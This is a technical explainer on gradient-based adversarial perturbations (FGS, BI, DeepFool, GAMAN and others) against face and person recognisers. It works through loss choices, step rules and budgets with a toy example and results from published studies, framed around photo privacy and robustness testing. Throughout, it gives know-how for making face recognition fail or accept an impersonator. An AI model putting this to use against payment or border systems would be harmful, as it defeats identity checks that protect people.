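# Gradient-ascent image perturbations against face and person recognisers: how the methods differ and how they compare

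## What the perturbations are and which recognisers they are tested on

An adversarial image perturbation is a small change to a photograph's pixel values that people can barely see but that makes a trained recogniser give a wrong answer. A recogniser here is a neural network that names the person in an image or decides whether two images show the same person. To disturb it, someone adds the perturbation t to the photograph x value by value and passes on x + t instead of x.

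The six methods compared below all compute the perturbation t from the recogniser's gradient. For a given photograph, the gradient is a list with one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the recogniser's error grows as that value rises. The methods are fast gradient sign (FGS), fast gradient value (FGV), basic iterative (BI), gradient ascent (GA), DeepFool (DF) and GAMAN. They date from 2014 to 2017, and researchers still test recognisers with them or their close descendants.

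### Who computes them, and why

Some people compute perturbations so that software cannot identify them in the pictures they post. Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017) proposed this use for social media in *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*. The usual alternatives, blurring or pixelating the face, spoil the picture and do little against modern networks. In his doctoral thesis, *Image Manipulation against Learned Models*, which includes the 2017 work, Oh (2018) rated adversarial perturbations as both natural-looking and effective, and blurring and blacking-out as neither. However, he noted that the perturbations work well only for someone who knows the particular recogniser they are aimed at.

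Developers run the same computation against their own products. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, built a software library for testing face recognisers before deployment, and used it on 15 ordinarily trained networks, nine networks with defences and two commercial services. They were concerned with payment systems and border control, where an attacker gains by going unrecognised or by passing as somebody else. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) also designed their method, in *DeepFool*, to measure how robust a classifier is. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) gives another reason to perturb images, which is that training a network on them can harden it against the same kind of attack.

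Oh describes user privacy and model security as dual problems with one objective. If a recogniser identifies only 5% of the perturbed photographs, their owner is well protected and the developer has a weak product. The developer has the network and can compute its gradients, but the owner seldom knows which network will process a photograph. This difference in access determines which of the later tests matter to each of them.

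### Three kinds of recogniser

A classifier works from a fixed list of known people. For each image it computes one number per person, the score, and the person with the highest score is its answer. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Writing s(y) for the score of identity y,

p(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(k)),

where the sum runs over everyone on the list. The log-loss is −log p(y) for the true identity y. It lies near zero when the classifier gives the true person almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Oh separates closed-world recognition, in which every test photograph shows somebody on the list, from open-world recognition, in which the system must also decide whether the person is on the list at all.

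Face verification does not need a list of identities, because it only compares two faces. The network turns each face into an embedding, a vector of fixed length, and the system measures the distance between the two embeddings. Yang and colleagues use the squared distance, D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖², and count two photographs as the same person when D falls below a threshold δ. Since the networks normalise their embeddings to length one, D equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity and lies between 0 and 4. They set δ at 1.432 for ArcFace, a widely used face network, and at 1.159 for FaceNet, an older one. These thresholds correspond to cosines of about 0.28 and 0.42. They chose each threshold on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public benchmark of face pairs, so the similarity required for a match differs slightly between networks. Kilany and Mahfouz call verification one-to-one recognition,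 and use "identification" for the one-to-many task of finding which known person a face belongs to.

Person re-identification takes a picture of a pedestrian, the probe, and searches for the same pedestrian in images from other cameras, the gallery. The images are usually low-resolution and show the whole body. The system ranks the gallery by distance from the probe and has no score for each identity that an attacker could lower. *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (2019) therefore perturbs gallery images to change their distance from the probe. *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (2020) uses a loss that disturbs the order of the ranking.

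FGS, FGV, BI and GA need only a quantity to increase, so they also work for verification and re-identification if a distance replaces the log-loss, as Yang and colleagues do for FGS and BI. DeepFool and GAMAN use the scores of wrong identities, which an embedding network doesn't produce. Running them on a face verifier therefore requires a substitute for those scores, and different researchers may choose different substitutes.

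### Dodging and impersonation

The goal of a perturbation is either dodging, where the recogniser fails to match a person to themselves, or impersonation, where it matches the person to a chosen other person. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging an obfuscation attack. Against a verifier, dodging means pushing D above δ for two photographs of the same person, and impersonation means pulling D below δ for photographs of two different people. A closed-world classifier always outputs a name from its list, so dodging it means making it output any wrong name.

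Yang and colleagues note that impersonation is generally harder than dodging. All six methods, in the form compared here, are dodging attacks. GAMAN and DeepFool steer the image towards a particular wrong identity, but the method determines that identity and may change it along the way. Dodging figures should therefore never be used in place of impersonation figures.

### A toy recogniser

The worked examples in the next three sections use a classifier small enough to calculate by hand. It knows three people, A, B and C, and its image has only two pixel values. The photograph shows A. Under a perturbation t = (t1, t2) the scores are

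A = 6 − t1

B = 2

C = 1 + 2·t1 + 4·t2

With no perturbation, the scores are 6, 2 and 1, and the classifier correctly predicts A. The softmax probability of A is 0.976 and the log-loss is 0.025. Under the perturbation (1, 1), the scores become 5, 2 and 7, so the classifier predicts C. The probability of A drops to 0.118 and the log-loss rises to 2.13.

The later sections also use the score difference, which is the score of a wrong identity minus the score of the true identity, A. A positive difference means that the wrong identity scores higher than A. In the unperturbed photograph, the difference is −4 for B and −5 for C. B's score therefore starts closest to A's, but changing either of the two pixels has no effect on B's score and a strong effect on C's.

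The toy example also shows why impersonation can require a larger perturbation than dodging. The perturbation (1, 1) is enough to dodge. To make the classifier output B, t1 has to exceed 4 so that A drops below 2, and t2 then has to fall below −1.75 to keep C down too. By the measure explained in the next paragraphs, the total change is about three times as large as for dodging.

### How large a perturbation may be

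Testers usually define "nearly invisible" by limiting the perturbation's norm, which measures its size. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes to pixel values, and the L∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. For example, a perturbation that changes two pixel values by 3 and 4 has an L2 norm of 5 and an L∞ norm of 4. The budget, ε, is the largest norm that the tester allows.

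An L2 budget limits the overall size of the perturbation, so a method can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. An L∞ budget sets the same maximum change for every pixel, and any number of pixels can reach it.

Oh and colleagues limit the perturbation to an L2 norm of ε = 1000, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the input size of one of their networks, has 150,528 values, so a perturbation spread evenly could change each value by about 2.6 levels, which few viewers would notice. They also describe this limit as 2% of pixels changed by 1/256, which does not match the norm. Two per cent of the pixels is about a thousand, and changing each by one level gives a sum of about 1000 but an L2 norm of about 32. A replication would do better to rely on the stated norm than on this description.

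Recent face-privacy experiments tend to use the L∞ norm. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) lets MI-FGSM, a later version of BI that follows a running average of past gradients, change each value by up to 16/255. If every value in a 224 × 224 image changed by the full amount, the L2 norm would be about 6,200, six times the 2017 budget. Comparing success rates from the two settings requires this conversion.

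### The common problem and the six methods

Oh and colleagues put the existing methods and their own into one frame. Each method looks for the perturbation that solves

maximise L(f(x + t), y) over t, subject to ‖t‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the photograph, y the true identity, f the recogniser and L a loss that grows as the recogniser's answer gets worse. The pixels of x + t must also stay between 0 and 255. No formula gives the solution for a deep network, so the methods start from the original photograph and move uphill on L along the gradient, once or many times. The frame fits DeepFool a little loosely. Its own objective is the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer, but its steps coincide with gradient ascent on a score difference, and Oh and colleagues include it on that ground.

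| Method | Loss L | Stopping rule | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | log-loss, −log p(y) | after 1 step | fixed size, along the sign of the gradient |
| FGV | log-loss, −log p(y) | after 1 step | fixed size, along the gradient |
| BI | log-loss, −log p(y) | after K steps | fixed size, along the sign of the gradient |
| GA | log-loss, −log p(y) | after K steps | fixed size, along the gradient |
| DeepFool | s(c) − s(y), where c is the wrong identity with the nearest estimated decision boundary | as soon as the answer is wrong, or after K steps | adaptive, just far enough to reach the boundary |
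| GAMAN | s(y*) − s(y), where y* is the wrong identity with the highest score at that step | after K steps | fixed size, along the gradient |

"Fixed size" refers to γ, the number that multiplies the gradient or its sign. The 2017 experiments used K = 100. The table follows the text of the 2017 paper, which describes ascent on the loss and treats GAMAN's y* as the most likely wrong identity. The paper's printed formulas differ from its text, with a minus sign in the update and an "arg min" for y*.

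FGS, also called FGSM, is the oldest of the six. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to support their hypothesis that such perturbations exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. If so, a perturbation that is quick to compute and defeats a linear model should also defeat a deep network. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult introduced FGV in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016), which presents it alongside FGS. They wanted more varied perturbed images to train on.

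Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced BI in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), where they fed perturbed images to a classifier through a phone camera. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes BI as FGS applied over several iterations, with a smaller change at each one and clipping to keep every pixel near its original value. BI is also called BIM or I-FGSM. GA is the iterative version of FGV, just as BI is of FGS, and Oh and colleagues list it without crediting an earlier paper. DeepFool was developed to measure robustness.

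GAMAN is the only one of the six methods that Oh and colleagues present as new. The name stands for "Gradient Ascent – Maximal Among Non-GT", where GT is the ground truth, meaning the person's true identity. Gaman is also a Zen Buddhist term for endurance, and the method aims to produce perturbations that still work after someone resizes or blurs the photograph. Because Oh and colleagues also chose the tests that compare GAMAN with the other five methods, the settings used for each method are worth checking closely.

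### Whose gradients

Every perturbation in the table requires a gradient, and computing one efficiently requires the network's architecture and trained parameters. Someone who has these has white-box access. A white-box test evaluates a perturbation on the recogniser whose gradients produced it.

Many deployed systems return only an answer, not the gradient. Oh lists three ways around this. The first is to estimate the gradient from the system's answers to slightly altered images, which takes thousands or even millions of queries for one photograph. The second is to train an imitation of the target and use its gradients. The third is to compute the perturbation on another available recogniser, the surrogate, and rely on transfer, which means that a perturbation made for one network also disrupts another. The owner of a photograph usually has only the third option, because they cannot query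 a stranger's recogniser beforehand.

### The photographs and networks of the 2017 study

Oh and colleagues used PIPA (People In Photo Albums), a public collection of personal Flickr photographs with 63,188 marked heads of 2,356 people. It is more varied than the usual face benchmarks because people appear in different clothes and at weddings, at conferences and on holiday, and some turn away from the camera or are seen from behind. The test set has 4,820 head crops of 366 people.

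They first trained a network to recognise people on a large database of other identities, then adjusted its last layer to the 366 test identities using a second set of 4,820 crops, about 13 per person. The result is a closed-world classifier with one score for each of these identities. They did this with four image networks published between 2012 and 2016 (AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152). They measured the recognition rate, which is the share of test crops the classifier still identifies correctly, so a lower rate means a stronger perturbation. Without any perturbation, the rate ranged from 83.8% for AlexNet to 91.1% for ResNet-152. Random guessing would give about 0.3%.

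This set-up favours the person making the perturbation in several ways. The user and the recogniser share one fixed network, and each knows that the other has it; the paper grants that this "may be unrealistic" and treats it as a starting point. Human annotators drew the boxes for the head crops, so no face detector has to find the head in the full picture first. The recogniser never retrains on perturbed photographs, although it may process them, for instance by blurring, before classifying them.

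The targets have also changed. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* tests four face networks that compare embeddings (IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace) on three collections of face photographs. Each network in turn is the target, and the attack has no access to its gradients. Software detects and aligns the face before the network receives it. The 2017 study remains useful for comparing the six methods, because all ran on the same photographs, networks and budget. Its recognition rates describe classifiers from before 2017, so they cannot be used to estimate how well a perturbed photograph would hold up against a face verifier in 2026.

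## Choosing the loss

A tiny change to one pixel value almost always leaves a recogniser's predicted name or match decision unchanged, so the gradient of that answer is zero and gives a method no direction to follow. Each method therefore climbs a loss, which varies smoothly with the pixels. For the same photograph, the gradients of different losses can point in different directions and differ greatly in length.

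### Log-loss and the confident recogniser

FGS, FGV, BI and GA use the log-loss. Putting the softmax formula into −log p(y) gives

L = −s(y) + log Σ exp(s(k)),

and differentiating with respect to the pixel values gives

∇L = −∇s(y) + Σ p(k)·∇s(k),

where both sums run over everyone on the list. The true identity y appears in each of the two terms. Collecting its parts leaves

∇L = (1 − p(y)) · [Σ q(k)·∇s(k) − ∇s(y)],

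where the sum now covers only the wrong identities, and q(k) = p(k) / (1 − p(y)) is identity k's share of the probability that the classifier gives to wrong answers. The bracket sets the direction, which raises a weighted average of the wrong scores and lowers the true one. The factor 1 − p(y) only changes the length. If the classifier gives the true person a probability of 0.999, the gradient is a thousandth as long as the bracket.

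In the toy recogniser, the score gradients are (−1, 0) for A, (0, 0) for B and (2, 4) for C. At the unperturbed photograph, B has 73% of the probability assigned to wrong classes and C has 27%, so the bracketed term is 0.27·(2, 4) − (−1, 0), or about (1.54, 1.08). The factor 1 − p(A) is 0.024, so the log-loss gradient is about (0.038, 0.026). At the perturbation (1, 1), where the classifier already outputs C, the gradient is (2.63, 3.50), about 95 times its original length. A method that multiplies the gradient by a fixed number will therefore take very small steps at the start of such a run and much larger ones later.

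FGS and BI use only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not weaken the attack unless it is too small for the computer to represent. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrate this failure in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They attacked a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 steps of PGD (projected gradient descent), which is essentially BI with an optional random starting point. On 1,000 test images, almost every entry of the log-loss gradient was exactly zero, and the attack had almost no success. They then divided all the classifier's scores by a constant, trying 10, 100 and 1,000. This preserves the order of the scores, so the classifier gives the same answers, but the gradient reappeared and the same attack became much more successful.

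Multiplying the toy recogniser's scores by ten gives 60, 20 and 10, and 1 − p(A) drops to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so small that p(A) rounds to one in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Someone who tests a recogniser with FGS or BI and sees no effect should check for zeros in the gradient before calling it robust.

### Score loss and score differences

The vanishing factor comes from the softmax, so a loss computed directly on the scores avoids it. The simplest is the score loss, −s(y), whose gradient is −∇s(y). Ascending it lowers the true identity's score but ignores the other scores, which is a weakness because only the order of the scores determines the classifier's output. If a perturbation subtracted 3 from every score in the toy recogniser, the score loss would rise from −6 to −3, but the classifier would still output A. The log-loss would stay the same, because adding the same amount to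 every score doesn't change the probabilities.

A score difference, s(k) − s(y), is also unaffected by such shifts. Its gradient is ∇s(k) − ∇s(y), with no factor that depends on the classifier's confidence. The attacker must choose k, and DeepFool and GAMAN choose it differently.

DeepFool looks for the wrong identity that the smallest perturbation could bring level with the true one. Around the current image it treats every score as a linear function of the pixels. The estimated L2 distance to the boundary with identity k is then

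(s(y) − s(k)) / ‖∇s(k) − ∇s(y)‖,

and the method takes the k for which this is smallest. An identity that trails by a wide margin can still be the nearest if its score responds strongly to the pixels.

GAMAN selects the wrong identity with the highest score. Oh and colleagues present this as an approximation to DeepFool's choice that avoids heavy computation. With 366 identities, DeepFool needs the gradients of all 366 scores at every step to compare the distances, whereas GAMAN finds the identity from the scores alone and computes the gradient of one score difference. The selected identity may change from one step to the next.

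The "arg min" in the 2017 paper's formula for this identity looks like a misprint for "arg max", because the supplement uses a separate symbol for the least likely label. Code that followed the printed formula would raise the score of whichever identity currently scored lowest.

The two rules give different targets for the toy photograph. B scores higher than C, so GAMAN starts with B, and the gradient of the difference is (0, 0) − (−1, 0) = (1, 0). DeepFool compares distances to the boundaries. B trails A by 4 and the gradient of its difference has length 1, so its boundary is at a distance of 4/1 = 4. C trails by 5, but the gradient of its difference is (3, 4), of length 5, so its boundary is at 5/5 = 1. DeepFool therefore aims at C. The last column below gives the L2 norm at which a straight-line move along each starting gradient would make C overtake A.

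| Loss | Gradient at the start | Its length | Norm needed in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | (0.038, 0.026) | 0.046 | 1.05 |
| Score loss | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.67 |
| GAMAN, B − A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.67 |
| DeepFool, C − A | (3, 4) | 5 | 1.00 |

The log-loss has by far the shortest gradient. Its direction is nearly the best because C's score is steep enough to affect the average even though C has only 27% of the wrong probability. GAMAN starts poorly because nothing can raise B's score, but it recovers quickly if the steps are small, which a one-step method cannot do. Once t1 passes 0.5, C replaces B as the runner-up and the gradient becomes (3, 4). GAMAN then reaches the boundary with a total perturbation of norm 1.08.

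The log-loss and GAMAN's loss also become more alike during a run. As one wrong identity's share q(k) of the wrong probability approaches one, the bracket in the log-loss gradient approaches GAMAN's gradient. Under the perturbation (1, 1), the log-loss gradient (2.63, 3.50) and GAMAN's (3, 4) already point in almost the same direction. This gives some reason to expect the choice between them to matter most in the first steps.

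### Log-loss against score loss in the 2017 experiments

The supplement to the 2017 paper contains a direct test. Oh and colleagues reran FGS, FGV, BI and GA with the score loss in place of the log-loss and marked these versions with the suffix -S. They also added FGMAN, which is GAMAN cut down to one step. Photographs, networks and budget stayed the same. For the one-step methods, these were the recognition rates in per cent:

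| Method | Loss | AlexNet | VGG | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | log-loss | 23.6 | 16.0 | 5.9 | 20.2 |
| FGS-S | score loss | 27.8 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| FGV | log-loss | 13.3 | 11.5 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| FGV-S | score loss | 21.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| FGMAN | score difference | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 11.5 |

On ResNet-152, changing FGS from the log-loss to the score loss cut the recognition rate from 20.2% to 4.3%. FGS discards the gradient's length, so the difference must come from its direction. On AlexNet, the same change made both one-step methods weaker. FGMAN was stronger than FGV on all four networks but weaker than both score-loss methods on ResNet-152. No loss was best on every network, so a tester who relies on a single step should try more than one loss.

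With 100 steps the differences disappear. BI and BI-S both left AlexNet at 1.2%, GA and GA-S both left it at 0.2%, and all four methods left GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 at zero. Oh and colleagues conclude that the choice of loss makes little difference, but a difference would be hard to detect with rates this close to zero.

The supplement's results on processed images leave more room for the losses to differ. There the recogniser resized and rounded each perturbed image, and in most conditions also shifted, blurred, cropped or added noise to it. The log-loss gave the lower recognition rate in 46 of 48 comparisons, which covered four networks, six kinds of processing and two pairs of methods. Its advantage never exceeded 1.8 percentage points on AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, but ranged from 2.1 to 7.7 points on ResNet-152. The largest gap was for GA on randomly shifted images, where the recognition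 rate was 37.3% with the log-loss and 45.0% with the score loss. The supplement describes the log-loss as "marginally better", which is fair for the first three networks but understates its advantage on ResNet-152. A plausible reason for the advantage is that the log-loss keeps raising the score of the leading wrong identity after the recogniser's answer has changed, while the score loss only keeps lowering the score of the true one.

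The supplement has no version of GAMAN that differs from GA only in its loss. GAMAN also used half of GA's step size, so its results on processed images cannot show how much the score difference contributes by itself.

### Margin losses in later robustness tests

GAMAN's loss has close relatives outside face recognition, where researchers usually call them margin losses. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven objectives for pushing an image towards a chosen wrong class t with the smallest possible perturbation. Their preferred one, with a minus sign to turn it into something to maximise, is

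min(s(t) − max over k ≠ t of s(k), κ).

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss measures how far the target's score leads the highest score among the other classes, and it stops growing once the lead reaches κ. For dodging, it measures how far the highest-scoring wrong identity leads the true one, and without the cap this is GAMAN's loss. Croce and Hein write it in this uncapped form, as −s(y) plus the highest wrong score, where s(y) is the true identity's score, and call it the CW loss. GAMAN's contribution is to climb this loss with a fixed step and a fixed number of steps.

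Carlini and Wagner tested the seven objectives on 1,000 attacks against a handwritten-digit classifier. The three that used softmax probabilities directly succeeded for only 44% to 74% of randomly chosen targets, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in range. The log-loss towards the target always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a quarter larger than those of the best score-based objective (average L2 norm 4.35 against 3.47, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1). They call the log-loss the worst performer of the seven, which does not fit these figures if failed attacks count.

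Their explanation starts from the finding that the target's score changed almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, so its softmax probability followed an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. They report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one. With gradients this different, no single constant can balance the loss against the size of the perturbation throughout the search. The passage switches between the log-loss and an objective on the probability itself, but the argument fits the second much better, because the gradient of −log p(t) carries the factor 1 − p(t), which is close to one at the start, when p(t) is close to zero. FGS, FGV, BI and GA do have the problem, because they use the log-loss of the true identity, whose probability starts near one, so the same factor starts near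 zero.

Later evaluations have mostly favoured score-based objectives. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports complete success with the score-based objective on two small CIFAR-10 networks, and warns that objectives on softmax outputs or the log-loss can stall where the loss is numerically zero. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), attacks using the score difference to the current runner-up, which could change during the run as in GAMAN, also reduced classifiers' accuracy more than attacks using the log-loss. A more thorough option in that paper is to run a separate attack towards each wrong class and keep the most successful. This is practical for ten classes, but the 366 identities of the 2017 study would require 365 runs per photograph.

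Croce and Hein made the largest comparison, on 43 classifiers trained to withstand L∞ perturbations. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. With the best of their standard PGD settings, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the log-loss and 50.42% under the CW loss, so attacks using the CW loss, a margin loss, caused errors on over four more images in every hundred. The two losses gave nearly the same results on classifiers trained against L2 perturbations, which agrees with the many-step results of 2017, which also used an L2 budget.

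Croce and Hein also propose a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR; "logit" is another word for score) divides the score difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Under standard PGD, its average result was 50.47%, almost the same as the CW loss's, but on individual classifiers the CW loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. In the toy recogniser, however, DLR starts at −4/5 and its gradient, (−0.28, −0.64), points away from C, the only identity that can win. Lowering the third-highest score widens the gap in the denominator, which raises the loss without bringing the answer closer to changing.

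Evaluators can use more than one loss. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's test suite, includes one attack on the log-loss and another on a targeted form of DLR, which is aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) gives attack diversity as the reason for building the suite. All these comparisons used ordinary image classifiers, so they are good evidence of how the losses behave but don't show much about the size of the effect on a face recogniser.

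### Distances between embeddings

A face verifier has no class scores to subtract, so the loss is the distance D between the embeddings of the perturbed photograph x and a reference photograph r. Yang and colleagues maximise D for dodging and minimise it for impersonation.

For embeddings of length one, D equals 2 − 2·cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so its gradient is −2 times the gradient of the cosine. Distance and cosine similarity are therefore interchangeable as the loss, as long as the method climbs one where it would descend the other. A method that uses only the sign of the gradient takes identical steps with either, and a method that uses the raw gradient needs twice the step size with the cosine.

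The gradient of D with respect to the pixels of x is

∇D = 2·Jᵀ(f(x) − f(r)),

where the matrix J holds the rate at which each coordinate of the embedding changes with each pixel value. If r is the photograph x itself, f(x) − f(r) is zero, and so is the gradient. This is the natural set-up for someone with a single photograph who wants to move its embedding away from where it was, and every method in the comparison would stay put. The remedy is to begin from a randomly perturbed copy within the budget, an option that Croce and Hein list as one of the two usual starting points of PGD.

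A random start gets the method moving, but slowly at first, because the gradient of D is 2·sin θ times the gradient of θ. If random noise has turned the embedding by one degree, the factor 2·sin θ is 0.035, compared with 2 at a right angle. Using a near-duplicate taken a second later as the reference causes the same problem, less severely. GA then starts slowly, as it does against a confident classifier, and BI again avoids this by using only the gradient's signs. Using a different photograph of the same person as the reference gives a usable gradient from the first step.

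GAMAN needs a runner-up identity, and a verifier with a single threshold δ has none. The nearest equivalent of a score difference is D − δ, but δ is a constant and drops out of the gradient. GAMAN on a verifier would therefore be GA on the distance D, with whatever step size the tester chose. A system that searches a gallery of enrolled people does have runners-up, and a tester could use the similarity to each person's stored embedding as that person's score.

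Yang and colleagues met the same obstacle when they adapted the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which needs scores. In its place they minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c·max(δ − D(x′, r), 0)

for dodging, where x′ is the perturbed photograph and c weighs the two parts against each other. The second part pushes the embeddings apart until their distance reaches the threshold, and beyond that it contributes nothing. It uses the threshold in the way a margin loss uses the runner-up's score, to mark where the wrong answer begins.

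A face network trained as a classifier produces class scores during training, so a tester who still has its last layer can use the log-loss. But the people in test photographs are usually not among the training identities. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) therefore labelled each photograph with the training identity the network predicted for it. In their comparison, attacks that used a loss on the embedding instead transferred better to other recognisers. The embedding losses displayed in the paper have the wrong sign for the update printed below them, but the pseudocode has the right sign for impersonation.

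### LOTS and the choice of a target

Zhong and Deng credit the first attack on the embeddings of a face network to Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*. LOTS, short for layerwise origin-target synthesis, takes a photograph, a layer l of the network and a target vector v for that layer. It then descends the loss

½·‖v − f_l(x)‖²,

where f_l(x) is the network's output at layer l. The target can be another photograph's representation, an average over several photographs or any vector at all. The method extends an earlier attack on scores, the hot/cold approach from *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, to deeper layers. Sabour and colleagues had already matched internal representations in this way, using a much slower optimiser.

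Rozsa and colleagues tested LOTS on VGG Face, a network trained on 2,622 identities. They took one photograph of each of twelve people, six of whom were not among the training identities, and tried to make each photograph pass as every identity in at most 500 steps. When the network acted as a classifier, they targeted either the softmax output or the mean embedding of the person to be imitated. The success rates were about 98.4% and 98.3%, respectively. For ten of the twelve people, the embedding target kept the perturbed photographs closer to the originals by their perceptual measure (they report eleven in the text).

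Rozsa and colleagues also attacked two systems that compared embeddings, one by Euclidean distance and one by cosine distance, with thresholds that accepted one impostor in a thousand. Every attempt succeeded, and the perturbations were even less visible than those against the classifier. They conclude that systems built on embeddings are easier to attack than the classifier. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks, because an attack on the classifier had to make it rank the imitated person above 2,621 others, while an attack on an embedding system only had to bring one distance below a threshold. The Euclidean threshold of 630.46 also shows that the VGG Face embeddings did not have length one, so the two distances defined different systems. LOTS followed the gradient of the Euclidean loss against both.

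Matching a chosen vector is a stricter requirement than crossing a decision boundary. *JMA* (2024) points out that LOTS accepts any point in the target class as its target, and instead targets the point that the smallest perturbation can reach. DeepFool chose C in the toy recogniser for the same reason, though it was choosing from a list of identities rather than among points in the embedding space. *FAME* (2026), a method for explaining which parts of an image a face recogniser relies on, still uses the original form of LOTS to move one photograph's embedding towards that of a chosen gallery photograph.

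## Choosing the direction and size of each step

Once a tester has chosen a loss, the method still has to turn its gradient into a change to the photograph. GA, BI and GAMAN repeat the same short routine at every iteration, and FGS and FGV run it once. With t the perturbation so far (zero at the start), one update goes as follows:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at x + t.
2. In FGS and BI only, replace each entry of g with its sign, which is +1, −1 or, for an entry of exactly zero, 0.
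3. Multiply the result by the step size γ and add it to t.
4. If t now exceeds the budget, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest perturbation of the permitted size.
5. Clip x + t so that every pixel value stays between 0 and 255.

DeepFool differs in the third line, where it works out a new multiplier at each step from the estimated distance to the boundary.

### Projection and clipping

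Under an L2 budget of ε, projection multiplies the perturbation t by ε/‖t‖, which shortens it but keeps its direction. Under an L∞ budget, projection clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε, which usually changes the direction. For example, with a budget of 2.5, L2 projection turns the perturbation (3, 4) into (1.5, 2), while L∞ projection turns it into (2.5, 2.5).

Clipping matters in very bright and very dark parts of a photograph. A pixel value of 254 can rise by only one level, whatever its gradient. If the second pixel in the example has this value, clipping after projecting reduces the L2 result from (1.5, 2) to (1.5, 1), which has a norm of 1.80 and leaves part of the budget unused. Clipping before projecting gives (3, 1) and then (2.37, 0.79), which is also permitted and uses the full 2.5. The order makes no difference with an L∞ budget, because both operations act on each value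 separately.

Oh and colleagues enforce both limits after every iteration. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which follows PGD's path through image space, projects first and then clips. A tester with an L2 budget should state the order of these steps and report the norm that the perturbations reached.

### The sign or the raw gradient

For a small perturbation t, the loss rises by approximately

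g·t = Σ gᵢ·tᵢ,

where the sum runs over all pixel values. The best direction is the one that makes this sum largest for a given size of t, and it depends on how the tester measures size.

If the L2 norm of t is at most ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality g·t is at most ε·‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the L2 norm of the gradient. It reaches this maximum only when t has length ε and points along g, so the raw gradient is the direction of steepest ascent under an L2 budget. Under an L∞ budget, each tᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others. Each product gᵢ·tᵢ is largest at tᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), giving a total rise of ε·Σ|gᵢ|, so the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient.

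In the toy recogniser, the log-loss gradient at the unperturbed photograph is (0.038, 0.026) and its sign is (1, 1). The initial rise in the log-loss per unit of perturbation is:

| Direction | Per unit of L2 norm | Per unit of L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.0459 | 0.056 |
| Sign of the gradient | 0.0452 | 0.064 |

With two pixel values the differences are small. They grow in a real photograph, where most gradient entries are much smaller than the largest ones. If the 150,528 entries for a 224 × 224 colour image followed a bell curve around zero, the sign would achieve about 80% of the raw gradient's rise per unit of L2 norm. The raw gradient would achieve about 27% of the sign's rise per unit of L∞ norm, because its largest entry would reach the limit while most other pixels barely changed. Choosing the wrong direction therefore loses much more of the possible rise under an L∞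 budget than under an L2 budget.

*Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* shows the trade-off on a photograph of a goldfish, which ResNet-152 misclassified after either one-step method was applied. FGS changed each value by at most 4 levels, and FGV by up to 17. But the total L2 norm, converted from the paper's per-pixel figures, was about 1,550 for FGS and 600 for FGV, so only the FGV perturbation would have fitted within the 2017 budget of 1000. FGV's largest change was about eleven times its root-mean-square change. The ratio would have been less than five if the changes had followed a bell curve, so this gradient was more uneven than the calculation above assumes.

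FGS spreads its changes over almost the entire image, including the background, while FGV concentrates them where the gradient is large. The paper's perceptual similarity score, computed by aligning two images and comparing their local structure, was 0.983 for the FGV version of the goldfish and 0.917 for the FGS version (1 means identical).

Oh and colleagues limit the L2 norm, which favours FGV and GA over FGS and BI in their comparison. They report that raw gradients generally disrupt recognition more than signed ones. In their supplement, this advantage appears at L2 norms up to 1000, but there is hardly any at 2000. However, the steepest-ascent argument holds only for small steps, and a one-step method makes the whole perturbation in a single step. With the score loss instead of the log-loss, FGS beat FGV on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 even under the L2 limit.

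The 2017 version of BI is also unusual because it takes signed steps and then projects them onto an L2 budget. Yang and colleagues pair signed steps with an L∞ budget in their face-recognition tests. The 2017 results cannot show how BI and GA would compare under an L∞ budget, where theory favours BI.

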